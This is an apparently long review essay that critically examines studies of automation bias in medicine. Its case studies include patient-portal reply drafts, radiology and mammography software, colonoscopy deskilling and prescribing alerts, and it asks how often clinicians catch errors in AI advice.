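The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw cues about the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. This suggests that trained physicians without the cues were probably still missing errors they could have caught.

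### Replies to patients

Many patients write to their doctors through online portals, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with these messages. A typical tool drafts a reply, which the physician reads, edits if necessary and sends. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports. The physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

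- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot and needed urgent attention
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Five noticed that a draft had missed ketoacidosis.

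Physicians probably didn't miss the misspelt drug name for lack of medical knowledge, since noticing it takes attention but no diagnostic skill. The last two drafts are different because their main fault was leaving out a danger. The warning signs were in the patient's message, so a physician who read only the draft might have found nothing wrong with it.

Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text and left the error in. Edits are therefore poor evidence that someone has checked a draft properly. This matters for interpreting live use, where clinicians have nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

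Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. They had little reason to think otherwise, because they didn't know about any errors they had missed.

No group of physicians answered the same messages without drafts, so the study can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis on their own. A busy physician writing from scratch might also mistake the child's illness for a stomach bug. The misspelt name is easier to attribute to the draft, which already contained it.

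### Accepting advice despite doubts

Clinicians may also accept a text that they have doubts about. To look for this, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and decisions separately. Fifty-nine registered nurses and nine physicians, recruited through a paid online panel, each read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated how far they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it.

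Participants rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted their 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, participants rejected 48.3% of the wrong advice and 13.2% of the right advice. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they had good reason to be suspicious, since more than half of the advice was wrong and they learned after each case whether they had judged it correctly.

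After adjustment for other factors, participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than right ones on the seven-point scale. The researchers conclude that lower trust in wrong advice does not necessarily mean that people will reject it. Some participants may have doubted the advice and followed it anyway, much as Melissa Beebe drew her patient's blood despite thinking the sepsis alert was wrong.

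Another possible explanation is that participants who rejected a wrong recommendation gave it low ratings, while those who accepted it trusted it as much as usual. This would also lower average trust. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that individuals recognised errors before accepting them. It would help to take only the participants who accepted wrong advice and compare their trust in it with their trust in right advice. If reviewers do accept advice they doubt, asking them to record their doubts would reveal errors that don't show up in their decisions.

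The 50% figure isn't a good estimate for physicians. Nurses made up 87% of the sample, and the researchers did not intend to test anyone's ability to diagnose independently. They also relied on participants to report their own professions.

### False research findings

Physicians also use language models to summarise medical research, and a false statement in a summary could affect how they treat many patients. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims backed by plausible explanations.

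The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts they read (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). On average, they rated the accurate abstracts 3.15 for accuracy and the false ones 2.88, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yesil concludes that the physicians accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. That overstates the result, because a gap of 20 percentage points, if real, would mean they had a useful ability to tell the two apart. But with only 80 ratings, the data are also compatible with no such ability.

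The experiment provides little evidence for Yesil's claim that polished writing is also to blame. True and false abstracts received nearly the same ratings for grammar and structure, so the experiment did not compare fluent text with clumsy text. Grammar ratings were also unrelated to whether physicians would act on an abstract. Physicians did give higher ratings for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on, but this may be because they already believed the claims.

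An abstract gives a reader little to check. A physician who knows the field may recognise that a claim contradicts established findings, but a false result on an unfamiliar question can look like a true one. Reading the text more carefully would not reveal an invented result that was internally consistent. Yesil recommends that hospitals require someone to check such summaries against the original study data before using them in treatment.

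### When nobody plants the errors

The results look much better when no errors are planted. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) had nine primary care physicians write management plans for 200 written scenarios, one physician per scenario. After finishing each plan, the physician read a recommendation from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. An automated grader compared the plans from before and after this step with published clinical guidance.

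The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Reading the recommendation improved the grades of 51 plans and lowered those of six (3.0%). In a separate count of harmful edits, physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of scenarios, dropped a required test in 3.5%, and dropped a required treatment, consultation or follow-up in 0.5%. These edits affected up to 16 plans, more than the six whose grades fell, perhaps because improvements elsewhere in a plan offset some of the harm.

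These rates may be low mainly because the model made few errors, rather than because the physicians caught them. In the researchers' separate tests on 3,200 scenarios, fewer than 1% of the answers from any version of Gemini contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign. At that rate, the physicians would have seen fewer than two major errors in 200 recommendations. The six worse plans aren't enough to calculate a catch rate, which also requires knowing how often the recommendation was wrong and what the physician did in those cases.

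In one case from the study, the physician did catch an error. The model recommended levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before tests had confirmed that the patient needed it. The physician rejected that recommendation and adopted other suggestions that were sound. Claim-by-claim review requires this kind of selection, but one case can't show how often physicians manage it.

The improvement in the plans is also less certain than it looks. No group of physicians revised their plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look. Another Gemini model graded the plans, and checking them against detailed guidance may favor long lists of tests and referrals. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

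A randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a model's assessments. The researchers tried to tell which clinical notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence against direct copying. Their method would probably have detected habitual copying, but it could easily have missed a few physicians who accepted an occasional wrong claim.

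## Does greater expertise protect against wrong advice?

To catch wrong advice, an expert usually has to know the right answer independently and stick to it when the AI disagrees. Expertise clearly helps people know the answer, but there is much weaker evidence that it helps them stick to it.

A short product shows how each part limits the result. Let k be the probability that an expert would be right unaided in a case where the AI is wrong. Let h be the probability that an expert who would have been right keeps that answer after seeing the wrong advice. When people answer before they see the advice, h is the same as RSR. Leaving aside the rare cases in which wrong advice leads someone to the right answer:

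catch rate ≈ k × h

Suppose a specialist knows the right answer 90% of the time and, when she knows it, sticks to it against wrong AI advice 60% of the time. A generalist knows the answer 60% of the time and sticks to it 90% of the time. Both catch 54% of the wrong advice. If both always stuck to the answers they knew, the specialist would catch 90% and the generalist 60%. Teaching people to stand firm therefore does little for those who don't know the answer.

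The experiments described earlier show that h can vary widely even when k is similar. The German dermatologists had a k of 0.51 and an h of 0.86. For the cancers that mammography software left unmarked, k was 0.46 and, assuming the readers with and without the software were equally skilled, h was also about 0.46.

An expert's overall accuracy is a poor guide to k, because software tends to fail on cases that people also find hard. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the British trial of mammography software described earlier. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it unaided. The software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones. The six most skilled readers found 79% of all cancers unaided, but only 40% of the difficult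 ones. Even very good readers may therefore miss many of the cancers that the software fails to mark.

### Specialists and other physicians given the same advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two, chosen at random. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

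The radiologists coped better with inaccurate advice than the other physicians did. In the two cases with inaccurate advice, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses right, compared with 17% of the other physicians, and 28% got both wrong, compared with 42%. These shares imply that the radiologists caught the wrong advice about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 38% of the time.

Much of this advantage could come from k. Radiologists were better at the task in general, and the accuracy of the advice affected them about as much as it affected the other physicians. Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. The experiment can't separate k from h, though, because nobody diagnosed the patients without advice.

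Radiologists were better at noticing that something was wrong. Both groups rated inaccurate advice as lower in quality, but the radiologists' ratings dropped two and a half times as much. Radiologists also rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label had no measurable effect on their diagnoses. Experts who say they are sceptical of AI may therefore be no better protected against wrong advice than those who trust it.

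Inaccurate advice was especially harmful in two cases involving known blind spots in reading chest X-rays, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Physicians have to know about these blind spots to look there when the advice points elsewhere.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong in both cases "susceptible" and conclude that individuals vary widely. But two cases per person are too few to tell a susceptible physician from an unlucky one. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each piece of inaccurate advice, 25% would catch both and 25% would miss both. In the study, 28% caught both and 28% missed both. So it is unsurprising that none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who was susceptible. Among radiologists, however, those with more experience were more accurate over all eight cases.

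Experience helped more clearly in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

### Whether software can hurt the best readers most

Wrong advice could reduce the accuracy of better experts more than that of weaker ones. When software misses a cancer, a weak reader who would have missed it anyway does no worse, but a strong reader who would have found it can be led to miss it.

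Povyakalo and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in the British trial, which had found no significant average effect of the software. They scored each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

The software helped the 44 less skilled readers find slightly more of the 45 easier cancers, an increase of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It led the six most skilled readers to miss more of the 15 difficult cancers, lowering the share they found by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Benefits for some readers and harm to others could therefore have cancelled out in the trial's average.

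This is better treated as a hypothesis, because the researchers decided how to divide the readers and the cancers after seeing where the software seemed to help or hurt. They also found no statistically significant effect among the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, where harm from wrong advice should have appeared.

Luck could also produce much of the same pattern. The researchers identified the six best readers using the same unaided readings that they used as the baseline for measuring harm. Readers who happened to do well in that session would tend to do worse in the other one, with or without software. Unaided, the six found 40.4% of the difficult cancers and the other readers found 29.3%. A fall of 14.5 points takes the six to about 26%, close to where they would be if their lead on these cancers had been mostly luck. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck mattered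 much, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they found. This only partly resolves the problem, because they still selected the six using the results that they then used for comparison.

Measuring experts' skill and their benefit from AI on the same cases can be misleading. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. When they measured both on the same patients, weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more from AI. When they used different patients for each measure, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

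### Experience, confidence and familiarity with AI

The radiologists in that study came from a larger experiment that recruited 227 professionals through remote radiology companies. They estimated the probability that each patient had various chest conditions, sometimes while seeing an AI's estimates. The researchers treated the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

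In a study by Yu and colleagues, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points, on a scale of 0 to 100. Years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI, either alone or in combination.

Other studies have found that less experienced readers gain more from AI. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* describes several, including one with 18 readers in which AI brought the sensitivity of those with under five years' experience close to that of readers with ten or more. But many of the studies it compared had only one reader at a given level of experience, so a difference between two people could easily be mistaken for an effect of experience.

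Neither result directly answers whether veterans catch more wrong advice, because both concern the overall benefit of AI.

Wrong predictions misled the radiologists as a group, even though they had been trained on the system and shown examples of its predictions beforehand. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the right answer, their average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points, although only 371 assessments involved predictions that far off. Probabilities that were too high also did more harm than those that were too low by the same amount. This differs from the harm done by missing marks on mammograms, perhaps because radiologists still see the condition named when its probability is low, which gives them a reason to consider it.

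*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI's predictions improved radiologists' judgements when they had been unsure but made their judgements worse when they had been confident. On average, the AI did not improve their diagnoses, even though it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

The researchers traced this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would have made the AI less useful, but it would still have helped in every case. In the researchers' model, the AI can make judgements worse because radiologists treat its prediction as independent evidence.

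Suppose a shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to put the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also reports pneumonia. If its report were independent evidence that tripled the odds, they would rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A misleading shadow can then lead both to the same wrong diagnosis, and their agreement makes the radiologist more confident in it.

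Information the AI lacks is more useful for checking its advice. Radiologists' diagnoses improved when they were given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Adam Hart had this kind of advantage when he noticed the dialysis catheter, which the sepsis protocol did not account for. Expertise should help most when the expert can examine the patient or has other information the system lacks, and least when both are working from the same image.

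Knowing one's own limits may matter separately from skill. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same experiment to compare each radiologist's average confidence with their actual accuracy. By this measure, a radiologist who is 90% confident on average is well calibrated if they are right 90% of the time. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more accuracy from the AI. The average gain was also about 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%.

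Calibration plausibly helps people decide when to defer, but the evidence is weak. The association was not statistically significant among the 140 radiologists, or when Martin used another standard measure of calibration. The evidence also does not show that better-calibrated radiologists catch more of the AI's errors.

Knowledge of AI has not reliably protected experts against wrong advice. Previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited in the chest X-ray experiment, and the physicians in Pakistan made more diagnostic errors when given flawed advice, despite their 20 hours of AI training. But people can use a tool without learning where it fails, and neither study tested whether teaching physicians a particular system's weaknesses would help.

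Radiologists also differ in how they treat AI in practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully, and it's unclear from the rejection rates alone which happened.

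### Learning from outcomes that an adviser is wrong

An expert who doesn't know the right answer in advance might still discover that an adviser is unreliable by seeing what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. For each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, the physicians decided whether to give a new drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive.

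The labels were false. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In the second experiment, 70% recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the right answer was zero.

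| | Highly sensitive label | Less sensitive label | True value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): share treated | 0.89 | 0.56 | |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): share treated | 0.78 | 0.37 | |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' estimates of the drug's effectiveness were almost exactly right for patients labelled less sensitive and too high for the others. Yet on average they left about 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive untreated, which would mean about seven fewer recoveries than if they had treated everyone.

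The physicians' choices made the false label look true. They gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared only these recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. But on average they left only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, so they had little to compare.

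This can't explain the second experiment, in which both groups of patients recovered equally often whether or not the physicians gave them the drug. The physicians left about 19 of the patients labelled less sensitive untreated, and most of those would have recovered anyway, which was plain evidence that the drug wasn't needed. Yet they rated its effectiveness well above zero. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to judge it more effective, perhaps because they had seen more people recover after taking it.

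In the first experiment, participants' general attitudes towards AI and their views of this system's reliability had no measurable effect on whether they followed the labels when treating patients. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, which suggests that medical training gives little protection against this kind of mistake. But they did not test the two groups side by side, so they can't say whether physicians are slightly better or worse.

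Medical knowledge also could not help participants with this task. The disease and drug were invented, and participants had no symptoms, test results or patient histories to compare with the label, so they could learn the right answer only from the outcomes. In real practice, a physician might doubt such a label because it conflicts with how a drug is known to work.

Following the label at first was also reasonable. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and physicians are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. They also suggest that physicians with more research training might have tested the label. Deference justifies the ratings in the second experiment less well, because even someone who trusted the AI's labels could have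 noticed that untreated patients recovered just as often as treated ones.

The experiment was easier than clinical practice in that participants learned the outcome immediately after every decision, whereas physicians in practice may wait months to learn whether a patient recovered, or never find out. If physicians can fail to recognise a bad adviser despite seeing 60 immediate outcomes, clinical experience may not teach them to either.

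### Whether using AI erodes the skill needed to check it

Regular use of AI could reduce k if experts get less practice at finding the answer themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can highlight possible polyps that the doctor might miss. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

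Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced detection software. In figures given by Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

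The study was observational and had no comparison group that had never used AI. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and detection may have changed with the season or for some unrelated reason. Sánchez calls the result an early signal. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution about the result but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave beyond its immediate effect on detection.

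*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using detection software. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
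|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the software. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the software were 0.93 times the odds before they started (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely for the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, but a smaller one remains possible.

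The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' skills may decline while they use AI and recover after they stop. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was on, a habit that could carry over into examinations without it. A temporary decline would still matter for oversight, because reviewers have to check an AI while they are using it.

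Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the software. It did not improve their detection rate while they had it, so they may have kept searching much as before. The inexperienced doctors are hard to judge because they were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. Three of the seven also did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

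The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe. Unaided detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors might have improved over three years even without AI.

All these studies measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is relevant to k. None tested whether doctors became worse at spotting polyps that the software missed while it was running. A doctor could keep all their unaided skill and still search less carefully with the software on, which would lower h but not k.

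People who learn their profession with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. The little evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with detection software later scored better on quality measures when working independently than doctors trained without it. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

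## Do time pressure, workload and rare errors make experts miss more?

An expert who could catch an error may still miss it because time is short, because checking takes too much work, or because errors are so rare that attention drifts. Writers on medical AI often merge these causes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, for example, describes people as least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. But the causes call for different remedies. Giving radiologists more time per scan may not help if they miss errors because errors are rare.

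There is little evidence so far that time pressure alone makes experts accept wrong advice more often. There is better evidence that people check too little even when they have time, and that they miss a larger share of the things they rarely see.

### Time pressure

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests work only if the share is high enough. Counting the cells would be more accurate but would take too long, so they usually judge by eye.

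Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this task to test the effect of a time limit. Of their 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants judged 20 images unaided and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second limit each. The AI was a real system that did well on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others.

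The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), a participant who had been right at first followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI corrected a participant who had been wrong. Switches to the wrong side were equally common with and without the time limit, at 19 in 280 estimates each.

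The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is much lower than the harmful reversal rate defined earlier would be. For example, if the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong in 100 of the 560 cases, the harmful reversal rate would be 38%.

When participants switched to a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the time limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for both claims is thin. There were only 19 reversals in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. The equal counts don't rule out an effect on frequency either, because they are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction,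 which is more than half of the 7% rate.

The time limit had a clearer effect on how much weight participants gave the AI. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Relying more on an AI when rushed can be sensible. The time limit raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it, although the difference between these increases could be due to chance. The AI also influenced participants when its estimates were poor, though less strongly.

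Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals might have happened anyway. A pathologist might estimate 27% one day and 23% two weeks later, crossing the 25% line without any influence from the AI. The researchers' scale also counts this variation as reliance, because it measures how far an estimate moved but not in which direction. If people are less consistent when they are rushed, part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may have nothing to do with the AI.

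A countdown is also an unusual form of time pressure. An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), points out that pathologists normally feel rushed by the number of samples waiting, not by a clock on each one. It also cites conflicting studies from outside medicine. One found that people relied more on automation when short of time, and another found that they relied on it less. In medicine, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites Heudel and colleagues as reporting stronger automation bias under time pressure.

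### The cost of checking

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even when people had only one task. Many researchers had thought it arose only when people had to do several tasks at once. The single tasks where it occurred typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking whether the automated answer was right took a lot of work (high "verification complexity"). The review shows only an association, and few of the studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with automation than without it.

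Checking medical advice can take as much work as producing it, as earlier sections noted. In prescribing, that work can grow quickly with the number of drugs and other relevant facts about the patient. A drug may be dangerous in combination with another drug, or because of an allergy, an illness or a test result. A patient with three drugs and three other relevant facts has 12 possible conflicts, three between pairs of drugs and nine between a drug and a fact. With eight drugs and nine facts, there are 100. If the software raises no alert, a doctor who wants to be sure there is no conflict has to consider all 100. An alert takes much less work to check because it names one drug and one problem.

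*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that used cases of these two sizes. In it, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed for nine fictitious patients. Every patient's list included one clearly unsafe drug that the students were supposed to leave out. For some patients, the software correctly warned about that drug. For others, it did not warn about it and raised a false alert about a safe drug. For the rest, the software was switched off.

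| Software | Missed the unsafe drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors that students made on their own. But when the software did not flag the unsafe drug, students caught only 22% of these errors, compared with 51% when they knew the software was off. In the previous section's terms, k was 0.51 and h was about 0.44, close to the figures for cancers that mammography software left unmarked.

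The students could have avoided nearly all of these mistakes. They had no time limit, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them in a drug reference built into the system.

Students followed 64% of the false alerts, even though they could check each one by looking up a single drug. The effort of checking can explain why they missed unsafe drugs when the software gave no alert, but it doesn't explain why they followed the false alerts. They may have thought leaving out a drug was the safer mistake. Hospital doctors, who often override drug alerts, may be less likely to follow false ones.

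The system also recorded when students opened the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed the cases in which students had opened it at least once. In those cases, students spent 34% of their time reading it when the software was off, 18.2% when the software's alerts were correct and 26.6% when the alerts were incorrect. Students who spent more of their time reading it made fewer errors. The researchers think it very likely that checking prevented errors, though more careful or knowledgeable students may also have checked more.

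Among students who looked up the drug named in a false alert, 45.9% still left the drug out, although the reference entry contradicted the alert. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera compare this with findings from aviation and process control, where people have looked directly at the information they needed without taking it in. A record that a reviewer opened the source is therefore weak evidence that they checked the advice against it.

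A heavier workload reduced checking but did not measurably increase errors. Students spent 33.6% of their time on the reference when a case had three drugs and 19.5% when it had eight. Based on the median time per case, that is roughly 55 and 63 seconds in total, or about 18 and eight seconds per drug. Automation bias was no more common in the larger cases. Interrupting students during a case to make them calculate a dose had no measurable effect either.

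These null results are weak evidence that workload is harmless. Students without alerts missed the unsafe drug about as often in small cases as in large ones (45.8% and 48.3%), so the larger cases may not have been hard enough to reveal an effect. After an interruption, students could see where they had stopped because the half-finished prescription was still on the screen, and they didn't have a ward full of other patients waiting.

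In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed unsafe drugs had a lower mental load than those who caught them. This also counts against the idea that people miss errors because they are overloaded. The students who missed the drugs may have done so because they put in less effort. Catching an error could also have raised the mental load, since noticing a problem that the software has not flagged gives a student more to think about.

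If low effort is part of the problem, clinicians can't use how hard a case feels to decide when to check the AI's advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and less burdened with the AI, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

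### Why people miss rare things

The effect of workload is clearest when people have to monitor an automated system while doing something else. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because other tasks compete for their attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The prescribing experiment fits this view, since its students had been told to double-check.

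Paying less attention to a reliable system is partly reasonable. Suppose a full check takes five minutes and catches every error. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a reviewer finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding an error takes more than 83 hours. A busy clinician could easily do more good by spending that time with other patients, unless the errors are serious enough to justify the checking.

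Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even when their task is to look for them. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

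People still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rarer. In 1,000 images, they miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher rate and three of ten at the lower rate.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers were more likely to miss targets when targets were rare, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten.

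One explanation for missing rare targets is that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" get used to giving that answer and, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes, may give it before they have finished looking. Another is that their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses at the 10% rate to mind wandering.

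People still miss rare targets when they are made to slow down, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. People found more rare targets only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done. This also increased false alarms, which suggests that rarity changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. More time per case may therefore do little to help reviewers who miss errors because those errors are rare.

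### Rare errors in AI advice

The visual search experiments varied how often a target appeared, not how often an AI was wrong, so applying their results to experts who review AI advice is an inference. Heudel and colleagues report that automation bias is stronger in low-prevalence cases, but a rare disease is different from a rare AI mistake, since an AI can often be wrong about a rare disease.

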